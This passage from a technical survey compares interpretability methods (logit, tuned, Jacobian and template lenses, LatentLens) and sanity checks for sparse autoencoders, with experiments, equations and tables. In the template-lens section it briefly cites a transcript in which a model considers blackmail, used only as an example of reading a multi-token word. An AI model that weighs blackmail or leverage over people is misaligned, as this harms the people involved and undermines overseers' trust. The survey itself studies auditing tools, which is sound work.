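At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. These results are better evidence than a probe's accuracy that the model uses the directions the lens relies on.

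A second test compared how the lens's prediction and the model's prediction changed, as well as by how much. The researchers replaced the part of an activation that lay along the ten most influential directions with the same part from another text, then checked whether the two predictions moved the same way. On Pythia 160M, the agreement was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, and it was best in the later layers.

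### Why the tuned lens can read "Paris" too early

A lens can pass both tests and still assign the wrong word to an activation. Suppose an early layer has a direction for "France", active with strength $x$, and the activation contains nothing else relevant. In 60% of the training text where this direction is active, later layers retrieve the capital and the model predicts "Paris" with near certainty. In the other 40%, it predicts "France".

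The tuned lens receives the same activation in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. If it gives "Paris" a probability of $q$, its average loss is

$$-0.6\log_2 q - 0.4\log_2(1-q).$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$, where it equals 0.97 bits. A lens that described the layer accurately, with 95% on "France", would have a loss of 2.62 bits. Training therefore favors a lens that ranks "Paris" first, although no layer has retrieved it yet. The lens would give the same reading in texts where no later layer retrieves "Paris".

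This reading is a good forecast of the model's output, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the layer contains "Paris". Training the lens against the model's own output keeps it from learning geography that the model lacks, but its reading of an earlier layer can still include facts that later layers supply. The two intervention tests wouldn't reveal this problem, because removing the "France" direction makes "Paris" less likely in both the lens's output and the model's.

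The logit lens gives "France" here, provided that the direction for "France" is the same at this layer as at the final layer. For the Jacobian lens, suppose the residual stream carries "France" through to the end, where its score is $x$, and the lookup gives "Paris" a score of $gx$ when it runs and zero otherwise. The derivative for "France" is then 1, and the average derivative for "Paris" is $0.6g$. With $g = 1.5$ and a large $x$, the model predicts "Paris" whenever the lookup runs, but the Jacobian lens ranks "France" first, with a score of $x$ against $0.9x$ for "Paris".

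With $g = 2$, "Paris" would score $1.2x$ and the Jacobian lens would also read it too early. The lens is therefore less prone to this fault, but not immune to it. Its advantage is largest when the lookup works like a switch, giving "Paris" a fixed score once "France" is clearly active. Making "France" slightly stronger then doesn't change that score, so the derivative for "Paris" is close to zero, while the tuned lens would still give "Paris" 60%.

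*Verbalizable Representations* reports this fault in Sonnet 4.5 and calls it a tendency to "skip ahead". One prompt asks for the color of a planet without naming the planet. The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the network onward. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but gives only meaningless fragments before 58%. On a protein sequence, the tuned lens shows the next letter, and on a poem it shows white space. Intermediate words sometimes remain lower in its list, as "Mars" does at some layers, where the predicted output ranks above it.

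The paper also finds that the trained matrix has almost no effect in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens's vectors point in nearly the same directions as the logit lens's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. When the researchers removed the trained offset, the two lenses gave almost identical readings. The tuned lens's better predictions at these layers thus come from the offset, which is the same for every input. Such an offset can lower perplexity by making common tokens more likely, but it reveals nothing about a particular activation. Belrose and colleagues studied much smaller models, where the matrix may do more. Their perplexity curves alone can't show whether it does. A lens with a trained offset and no trained matrix would be a useful control.

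### The three lenses compared on hidden steps

To compare the lenses, *Verbalizable Representations* uses six sets of prompts where the model should need an intermediate word that is neither in the prompt nor the next token. They cover:

- questions that take two steps, like the one about the planet;
- questions in other languages, where the model may use an English word along the way;
- arithmetic with several operations;
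- passages that suggest a concept without naming it;
- the first lines of rhyming couplets, where the model may plan the rhyme;
- misspelled words.

For each prompt, the researchers chose one position in advance and checked whether the expected word was among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. They repeated this for a range of $k$ values and combined the results into one score, which is 1 if the word always ranks first.

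They also tested whether the directions matter to the model. In one test they removed a lens's direction for the intermediate word and measured the change in the output. In another they swapped two words, such as one country for another. If $v_s$ and $v_t$ are a lens's directions for the two words and $V = [v_s\;v_t]$, the swap is

$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\tilde{c} - c).$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, so $c$ gives the amount of each of the two directions in the activation, and $\tilde{c}$ is $c$ with its two entries swapped. The rest of the activation stays the same. The swap succeeds if the model's answer changes to the one that fits the new word.

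| Test | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the intermediate word | Second | Last, with almost nothing on two sets | First on all six sets |
| Effect of removing its direction (two-step questions) | About half the Jacobian lens's | About half the Jacobian lens's | Largest |
| Swapping two words | Less often successful | Less often successful | Most often successful, on three sizes of model |
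| Matching the model's next token | In between, at most layers | Best at every layer | Worst at most layers |

The Jacobian lens was modestly better than the logit lens at finding the word on the two-step questions and the suggested concepts, and substantially better on the other four sets. The tuned lens found almost nothing on the suggested concepts and the couplets. In both sets the next token is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token can't be expected to find the word.

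The tuned lens is best at what it was trained to do and worst at finding hidden steps. That fits the "Paris" example, but the test partly favors the other lenses. It leaves out every case where the intermediate word is also the next token, where the tuned lens would do well. It also counts a word as found if it appears at any layer, so a lens that gives different words at different layers has more chances than one that repeats a single answer.

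The extra chances probably don't explain the Jacobian lens's success. In a separate experiment, Sonnet 4.5 copied an unrelated sentence while following an instruction to think about a topic, such as citrus fruit. Words for that topic often reached the top of the Jacobian lens's list. Without the instruction they almost never did, so the lens rarely produces such words by chance.

The swaps are the best evidence that the labels are right, because the new answer has to match the new word. But although 42 of 48 swaps gave the expected answer for facts about countries, none of 48 did for relations between numbers. In those cases, the expected answer often appeared after the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

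A successful swap could also have a simpler explanation. The directions for "France" and "Paris" might share a general component for French things. Replacing "France" with "China" would then change the answer to "Beijing" directly, even if the model never used "France" as a step. If so, swapping the answers themselves should work about as well at the same layers. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate words worked much better, which supports the two-step account. On Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well for some prompts, so the simpler explanation remains possible for those prompts.

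### A template for words of several tokens

All three lenses score single tokens, so none has an entry for a word like "photosynthesis" that the model splits into several. *Verbalizable Representations* describes a fitted method for such words, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that end just before the word would naturally appear. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the end of these passages to get $\mu_w$, and calculated

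$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. Under standard assumptions, the resulting direction best separates passages leading up to the word from the others. A researcher reads an activation by comparing it with every word's direction.

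The method can be seen as an approximation to the Jacobian lens. If activations followed a normal distribution and the probability $g(h)$ of saying the word depended only on the activation, a result called Stein's lemma would give

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(h)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(h)(h-\mu)\big].$$

The left side is an average derivative, close to what the Jacobian lens uses. The right side is the template, up to scale. Neither condition holds exactly in a real network.

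The template lens does much better than the Jacobian lens on words of several tokens. In a transcript where the model considers blackmail, the Jacobian lens gives only the fragment "black", while the template lens gives the whole word. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian", and swapping the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven one changed the answer to "German". On two-step questions, the template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but the Jacobian lens got sharply worse as the words got longer.

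But the template lens sometimes skips ahead in early layers, just as the tuned lens does. Both learn from the activations preceding a word, and the passages that lead up to "Paris" often have an active "France" direction too. The fault comes from fitting a linear predictor of what the model will output, and it doesn't depend on gradient descent, since the template lens wasn't trained that way.

The template lens also has faults. It ranks a few words high in many transcripts where they are irrelevant, and the researchers deleted those words from the list. Even when the model's actual next word was in the lens's vocabulary, the lens put it in the top ten only 67% of the time at the final layer. In the same paper, the researchers also train a language model to propose longer phrases, a method they call the oracle lens.

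### Where the Jacobian lens falls short

A fragment can be ambiguous as well as incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", the response of living things to day length. If the Jacobian lens shows only "photo", an auditor can't tell which of many words it belongs to.

The lens also covers only a small part of each activation. In Sonnet 4.5, the best approximation of an activation using about 25 of the lens's directions never accounts for more than 10% of its variance. The rest includes information that the model uses. When the model read a sentence in the past tense, a probe for tense moved by six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list. The researchers had removed the lens's directions from the probe, so it detected information that the lens missed. A word's absence from the top of the list is therefore weak evidence that the model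 isn't representing the concept.

In the first third of the network, the readings are mostly noise. *Verbalizable Representations* leaves open whether the early layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or hold such content in a form that the averaged derivatives miss. A revision called the R-lens supports the second explanation. As the derivatives pass backward through the network, it treats certain nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers so that fewer errors build up over many layers. It doesn't change the model's own computation.

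On the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens reads "basketball" at the word "Jordan" from layer 4, while the Jacobian lens does so only from layer 20. On a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens finds "Japan" at layer 2 and the Jacobian lens finds it at layer 14. Removing the R-lens's directions for intermediate words also hurt the answers more than removing the Jacobian lens's, on nearly all the models tested. This held even when the removal was limited to the first half of the layers, except on two smaller models. It suggests that the early readings are not another case of skipping ahead, so some of the early noise comes from the Jacobian lens itself. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models, and its lead grew with model size.

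In a replication on GPT-2, the logit lens ranked the model's next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small version (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 layers in the medium version. This is partly expected, since the Jacobian lens is also the worst of the three at matching the next token in Sonnet 4.5, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is more troubling because its averaging over later positions should help there. Neither test looked for intermediate words, so the replication doesn't contradict the main comparison, but it suggests that the Jacobian lens may not be useful on every model.

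The replication also produced a false success. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$ seemed to make the Jacobian lens win at seven of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts it gave only nine different top tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often the right answer, so a lens can score well by predicting them regardless of the activation. The simplest check is to read the top tokens, and a better one is to compare the lens's score with that of a list of tokens ranked by frequency.

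An independent review of the Jacobian lens was more favorable. The reviewer reproduced several of the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B with matrices averaged over only 25 texts, and noted that versions of the lens that ignore later positions only slightly outperform the logit lens at finding intermediate words. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the researchers' choice to look at what the model might say later, rather than from correcting the coordinates. The reviewer considered the lens useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model but less useful for confirming them, a distinction that also matters when the lens is used in safety audits.

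### Function vectors that no lens can read

If a lens can't read something, a trained correction might seem the obvious remedy. Nadaf tested this with function vectors, which make a model perform a task without being shown examples of it. To make one, Nadaf averaged the activations at the last token of prompts that include worked examples of a task, such as naming capitals, and subtracted the average for prompts without examples. Adding the vector $f$ to the activation on a new prompt,

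$$h' = h + \alpha f,$$

often makes the model do the task. Nadaf tried this with 12 tasks and six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and looked for the answers with the logit lens on prompts without examples or steering.

A method counted as successful if it reached 10%. Steering the model with the vector and finding the answers with the lens both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model. In ten, only steering succeeded, and in three, only the lens did. One of the largest gaps was for capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where steering at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy, but the right token was in the lens's top ten in only 5.6% of cases at its best layer.

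Nadaf then trained a correction for each layer and repeated the readings. Thirteen of the 14 gaps in this part of the study remained, and the other barely closed, with the lens's score rising from 4.7% to 12.8%. Nadaf doesn't explain why the paper counts 14 gaps here and ten elsewhere. He concludes that the gaps don't come from differences between the layers' coordinates.

The correction was too limited to show that. It could rescale and shift each of the activation's numbers separately, but it couldn't mix them:

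$$T_\ell(h) = (1+\delta_\ell)\odot h + b_\ell$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correction has about 8,000 parameters per layer, compared with about 17 million for a full tuned lens. Such a correction cannot realign an answer that lies along a direction combining many coordinates, as it would after a rotation. The training target also differed from the tuned lens's. Nadaf trained the correction to reproduce the final activation with the smallest squared error, so it mainly fitted whatever varies most in that activation, which may not include the answer. The layers that needed the largest corrections tended to become less readable. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues would have closed the gaps.

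Using a more flexible nonlinear probe and a control task, Nadaf recovered answers in five of the ten cases. For the first letter of a word in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the probe's top ten included the right answer 91.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the control and 8.1% for the logit lens. In the other five cases, no method found the answer.

Even those five don't show that an answer was hidden in the activations, because the lens read the model without steering, and the vector may start a calculation that wouldn't otherwise happen. When Nadaf passed the vectors through the unembedding matrix, even those that steered with over 90% accuracy gave meaningless tokens, which suggests that they carry something closer to an instruction than an answer.

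The two scores also measure different things. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few tokens of the output (five for most tasks), while the lens was scored on the next token alone. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, and its highest score for capitals, 5.6%, came from that layer. A low score there means the unsteered model was not about to say the answer. Steering also had more chances to succeed than the lens did, because Nadaf reported the best result over all the layers and eight steering strengths.

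### Reading image patches without training

Training a lens also did not help with images. A vision-language model cuts an image into patches, turns each into a vector and gives these vectors to a language model as if they were tokens. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) asked whether the activations at these positions correspond to words. They applied two lenses that need no training, the logit lens and the embedding lens. The embedding lens compares an activation with the vectors that the model looks up for its input tokens.

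They also proposed a third method without training, LatentLens. They ran the language model on about three million image captions and stored activations for the words in them at several layers. To interpret an image patch, LatentLens finds the stored activations closest in direction to the patch's own and returns the words they came from, along with their captions. For a patch showing a clock tower, it might return the word "clocks" from a caption about a stone tower with gold clocks.

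GPT-5 judged whether any of the top five words matched the patch. It accepted 68% of patches with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens, averaged over 15 models and all the layers tested. The judge agreed fairly well with people on 1,020 examples (Cohen's kappa was 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Krojer and colleagues also tried the tuned lens and found that it didn't improve on the logit lens.

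The tuned lens learns to match the model's next-token prediction, which is probably the wrong target for describing an image patch. On one image containing written words, the logit lens returned "potato" for a patch where LatentLens returned "couch", apparently because "potato" is a likely word after "couch". A better prediction of the next token would still not describe the patch. The vectors for image patches, even at the input, are often most similar to text activations from layers 8 to 16, which helps explain why comparing them with the input or output vocabulary works badly.

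LatentLens has no trained parameters, but it depends heavily on the choice of captions. It can only return words from those captions, and captions of everyday scenes contain many words that would fit an ordinary photograph. The judge also accepted words for things elsewhere in the image and for loosely related ideas. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of captions may have influenced the judgments. The exact number of captions matters little, since using 1% of them lowered the score only from about 72% to 67% in a test on three models. A control with words drawn at random from the captions would show how many matches are due to chance. The researchers have not tested whether changing what LatentLens reads would change the model's answers.

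## Sparse autoencoders given random networks and random dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from activations, without labels or a list of words. It might therefore reveal concepts no researcher thought to look for, but the lack of labels also makes the dictionary hard to check. Researchers usually judge it by how well it rebuilds the activations and how easily a language model can describe its entries. Two groups tested such measures with random controls. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on networks with random weights. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept part of the SAE itself at or near random values.

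### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of scores $z$, most of them zero, and the decoder turns the scores back into an approximation of the activation:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

The function $\sigma$ sets low scores to zero. Each $d_j$ is a direction in activation space, and these directions form the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the activation has numbers. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 entries for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google whose activations have 2,304 numbers.

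The reason for such a large dictionary is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. If so, an SAE that rebuilds activations from a few entries might find those directions. The standard loss combines the two aims:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1\big]$$

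The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes the sum of the scores, so that the SAE uses few entries. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Some designs limit the active entries in other ways. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores for each activation, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations at once, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry.

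Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a method that always returns the average activation.

### Why reconstruction does not settle the dictionary

Suppose a network represents "red" and "square" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, $r$ and $s$, and a red square as $r+s$. An SAE with entries for $r$ and $s$ can rebuild this exactly with two scores of 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. An SAE with an entry for the combined direction, $(r+s)/\sqrt2$, can also rebuild it exactly, with a single score of about 1.41 and a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. If red squares are common enough, the loss is therefore lower with an entry for them, even if the network always handles color and shape separately.

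In other cases, different dictionaries can achieve about the same loss. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had directions of their own, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. The researchers trained several TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. The SAEs almost always found the 80 separate features, but a dictionary entry for the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another SAE. Three well-spread directions with positive scores are enough to reach any point in a plane, so an SAE can divide the plane up in many ways.

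Real activations give similar results. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. They counted a dictionary entry as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had an entry with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share, but it leveled off at about 8%.

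The unstable entries as a group covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE, so they were not pure noise. But removing them did little harm to reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four unstable entries for every stable one. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) likewise found that individual entries differed between SAEs with different starting weights, but results based on the whole dictionary were nearly identical. An auditor can therefore rely more on a claim about the region a group of entries covers than on a claim about one entry from one SAE.

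### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Their dictionaries had 64 entries for every number in an activation, with 32 active at a time. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained matrix;
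- the same, but with the trained token vectors and unembedding matrix left in place;
- a control that used the trained weights but replaced the vector for each token with fresh random noise, so that the same word had a different vector every time.

To score an entry, Llama 3.1 70B first read texts in which the entry was most active and described what they had in common. It then used that description to judge whether the entry was active on marked tokens in new examples. The entry's score was the AUROC of these judgments, and 100 entries were scored per SAE.

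On Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomized models overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Two sampled entries from the trained model's first layer scored 0.961 and 0.970, and two from the control's first layer scored 0.503 and 0.497. The method therefore gives high scores to randomized models as well as trained ones, though not to everything. On explained variance and similar measures of reconstruction, the trained and randomized models also tended to be closer to each other than to the control.

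The individual descriptions show that the score tracks meaning only loosely. One high-scoring entry from the trained model responded to "Kre" in names such as Kreber and Kregen. Llama described it as a prefix "Re", often indicating repetition, return or renewal, and this description scored 0.961. An entry in a later layer responded to the company name Procter & Gamble. Llama described it only as fragments of words, and this description scored 0.713. The score depends on how well the judge can predict activity from a description, so a wrong description of a simple entry can score higher than a vague description of a more interesting one.

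The score is also a poor measure of the SAE as a whole. On Pythia 1B, SAEs with only two dictionary entries per activation dimension and four entries active at a time reconstructed the activations much worse than standard SAEs, but their entries scored about the same.

### What the average score missed

Heap and colleagues expected the random networks to give simpler entries, so they measured the entropy of each entry's activity across tokens. The entropy is zero for an entry that responds only to the token "tasks" and high for one that responds equally to many tokens.

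In the trained models, average entropy rose from early layers to late ones. On the paper's scale, the two sampled entries from the first layer of Pythia 6.9B had entropies of 0.009 and 0.050, and two from layer 24 had 0.738 and 0.448. In the randomized models, entropy was generally lower and didn't rise with depth. One entry from layer 20 of a fully randomized model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and "Stark Raving Solutions", which share little besides that token.

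High entropy alone isn't a sign of meaning, since the noise control also had consistently high entropy. It is more informative when considered together with the accuracy of an entry's description. Only the trained models had entries that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. In the randomized models, entries that responded to many tokens tended to have poor descriptions.

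So a high average score can come from a dictionary of token detectors, and it is not evidence that an SAE has found anything the network learned. The detectors can still be accurate, because a random network does preserve which word it has read. An entry for "Stark" describes such a network correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat that entry as a product of training. The average also concealed a kind of entry that only the trained models' dictionaries contained.

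Two earlier comparisons had favored trained networks. In one, Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores were higher for a trained one-layer transformer than for a random one. Heap and colleagues consider this consistent with their own results, because the random versions of their smaller models also scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew.

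In the other comparison, which used transformers trained on chess, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest the difference comes from the data. In language, a rare word often corresponds to a rare concept, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare or correspond to any one token. The Othello results are consistent with this, since probes could not recover the board from an untrained network. Random networks are therefore a more revealing comparison when the concept isn't visible in individual tokens.

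### Two sources for structure in a random network

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. The first is that the text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. Suppose the input is a mixture of a few active features, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are feature directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

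$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can look for them just as before.

The second explanation is that random layers add sparse structure. To test this, the researchers passed artificial sparse data and Gaussian noise of matching mean and spread through a small random network. SAEs could rebuild the original sparse data with much sparser scores than they needed for the original noise. The difference was much smaller for the network's outputs, which suggests that these outputs are fairly sparse whatever the input. Real word vectors also became easier to rebuild sparsely after passing through a random network. The researchers leave open which explanation matters more.

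The noise control suggests that the layers and the consistent form of the input words account for different parts of the result. The control's activations had passed through many layers, yet the dictionary entries could be described no better than chance. Any sparse structure that layers add could help an SAE reconstruct activations, but it wouldn't make the entries describable unless each word entered the network in a consistent form. This evidence is only suggestive, because the control's layers had trained weights, and random layers might behave differently.

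Gerasimov and colleagues found a measure that distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than descriptions do. They trained SAEs from different starting weights on a random GPT-2 and checked how many dictionary entries reappeared. Over a wide range of matching thresholds, the SAEs for the trained network kept a large stable set, while the stable share for the random network collapsed. Entries from the random network could still get high description scores.

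One possible reason is that GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, while these dictionaries had 16,384 entries. If a random network's activations encode little except token identity, each SAE has to leave out or merge most tokens, and different SAEs may leave out or merge different ones.

Stability is an imperfect test, however, because SAEs can be consistently wrong. In the earlier example, every SAE could learn an entry for red squares because the loss favors it. Stability also depends on the type of SAE. SAEs with the standard penalty had 0.3% unstable entries, compared with 9.8% for TopK at a similar number of active entries, but they explained less of the variance (0.833 against 0.892). Stable entries therefore still need testing, although unstable ones are poor candidates for basic units of the network.

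### A synthetic test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues created the features themselves, so they could check directly whether SAEs recovered them. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs, giving each the correct number of dictionary entries and the correct average number of active entries. They counted a true feature as recovered if some entry had a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 with it.

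In the easier setting, every feature was equally common. In the harder one, frequencies ranged from about three per million activations to about six per hundred, because features in real models also vary widely in frequency.

| Design | Equally common features | Features of varying frequency |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% recovered | 43% recovered |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none recovered | 7% to 9% recovered |

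Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size. In the easier setting, the three designs that failed still had an explained variance of about 0.67, although BatchTopK, one of the three, recovered only three of 3,200 features. In the harder setting, all four designs reached about 0.71, so explained variance did not distinguish TopK from the others, even though it found several times as many features.

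The range of frequencies explains part of the harder result. Korznikov and colleagues spread the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times any feature is active:

$$\frac{10^{-1.2}-10^{-1.544}}{10^{-1.2}-10^{-5.5}} \approx 0.55$$

An SAE can therefore come close to a good score with those features alone. The rarest ones contribute almost nothing to explained variance, so learning them barely reduces the loss. This matters for auditing because a dangerous behavior may depend on a concept that rarely comes up.

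The result in the easier setting is more surprising. TopK recovered the features almost perfectly, so the data contained enough information to find them. The other designs therefore failed because of how they search for a sparse solution. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on each activation leaves less room for alternative solutions.

This is direct evidence that a dictionary can be wrong even when its reconstruction looks good, but it comes from artificial data with independent features. TopK again came closest to the true features on a separate benchmark with correlated features. It may still not be the right choice for real models, where nobody knows the true features.

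### Random directions in a real model's dictionary

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training. A soft-frozen decoder's directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. A frozen encoder keeps its random directions for detecting features, but training still adjusts its thresholds and the decoder.

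They used four measures. The first two were explained variance and a description score like the one Heap and colleagues used, measured here as accuracy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The third was sparse probing, which picks the single entry that best separates examples of a concept from other examples and uses it as a classifier. The fourth was causal editing, in which they transferred some of the scores for "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model's output then placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as the language its people speak.

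The paper's summary reports that the restricted versions match trained SAEs on three of these measures: 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these figures don't all belong to the same version. The first and third come from the soft-frozen decoder and the second from the frozen decoder. Here are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

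| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No restricted version matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across three layers in two models, and two SAE designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of sparse probing, and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. With only three training runs per version, the remaining comparisons could easily have missed real differences.

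The scores also need to be compared with what guessing or doing nothing would achieve. Guessing gives 0.5 on sparse probing. The editing score averages whether the intended fact changes and whether other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would also score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is close to that, while the trained SAE's 0.720 is well above it. In the two other layers tested, even the trained SAEs scored only between 0.51 and 0.53, so a near tie there mostly shows that the test didn't work.

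### What the restricted versions still learn

The restricted versions are only partly random, because the encoder still learns when the decoder is frozen. The encoder determines when an entry is active, which is what description scores and sparse probing depend on. Entries can therefore track a concept even when the decoder is frozen or soft-frozen.

The frozen encoder is a better control for these measures, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its entries had description scores above 0.7, while the average for the trained SAE was 0.90. Its sparse probing score of 0.638 is still well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of random entries will happen to track almost any common concept. Picking the best entry for each concept is a search, so a good score for that entry is little evidence about the rest.

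The soft-frozen decoder has a different kind of freedom. Suppose an entry starts at a random direction $s$, and the network uses a feature direction $u$ at right angles to it. The entry can move to

$$d = 0.8s + 0.6u,$$

which has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its start. Its similarity with $u$ is 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so this entry has learned a great deal about $u$ without breaking the rule.

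Several entries can do better together. If four entries with unrelated starting directions all move toward $u$ in this way, their sum has a similarity with $u$ of

$$\frac{4\times0.6}{\sqrt{(4\times0.6)^2 + 4\times0.8^2}} \approx 0.83.$$

That would pass the threshold of 0.8 that the researchers used for recovery in their synthetic test.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen decoder can almost never represent a given feature. They calculate that the chance that any of the decoder's 73,728 starting directions is within 0.8 of the feature is below $10^{-315}$. The calculation is correct, but it only rules out a single entry matching the feature that closely. The partial matches described above are still possible and may be enough for editing.

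Their own experiment with tighter limits helps test this. The table also lists the greatest similarity that an entry could reach with a direction at right angles to its starting direction. The bottom row shows the frozen decoder with the same kind of random start, which differs slightly from the one in the previous table.

| Required similarity to the start | Possible similarity to a new direction | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
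|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues stress how little sparse probing and editing change between 0.80 and 0.95. But when the directions are completely fixed, editing falls by another 0.12 and explained variance by 0.26. Editing scores vary by about 0.03 to 0.05 between training runs, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but it suggests that the small learned part of each direction contributes much to performance. Sparse probing doesn't fall, as expected, because it doesn't use the decoder.

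The researchers also found that the decoder directions in an ordinary SAE were still close to their random starting points after 5% of training. By then, explained variance had reached 0.80, and its final value was 0.86. They suggest that SAEs get most of their performance from small adjustments to random directions. That may be true of reconstruction, but small adjustments can carry real information, as the example shows.

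A description score of 0.90 means much less once a nearly random decoder gets 0.87, so a new SAE design should have to beat all three frozen versions on whatever measure its designers cite. The results don't show that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a rejection of SAEs.

### SAEs against probes trained on labels

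Another test of a dictionary is whether it helps with a task that has a known answer. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball, and ran them on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they picked the SAE entries whose average activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a linear probe on those. The baselines were five ordinary classifiers trained on the full activations.

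The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to the baselines would improve on the baselines alone. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on test data. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding a method can lower test performance when it does best on the validation data by luck.

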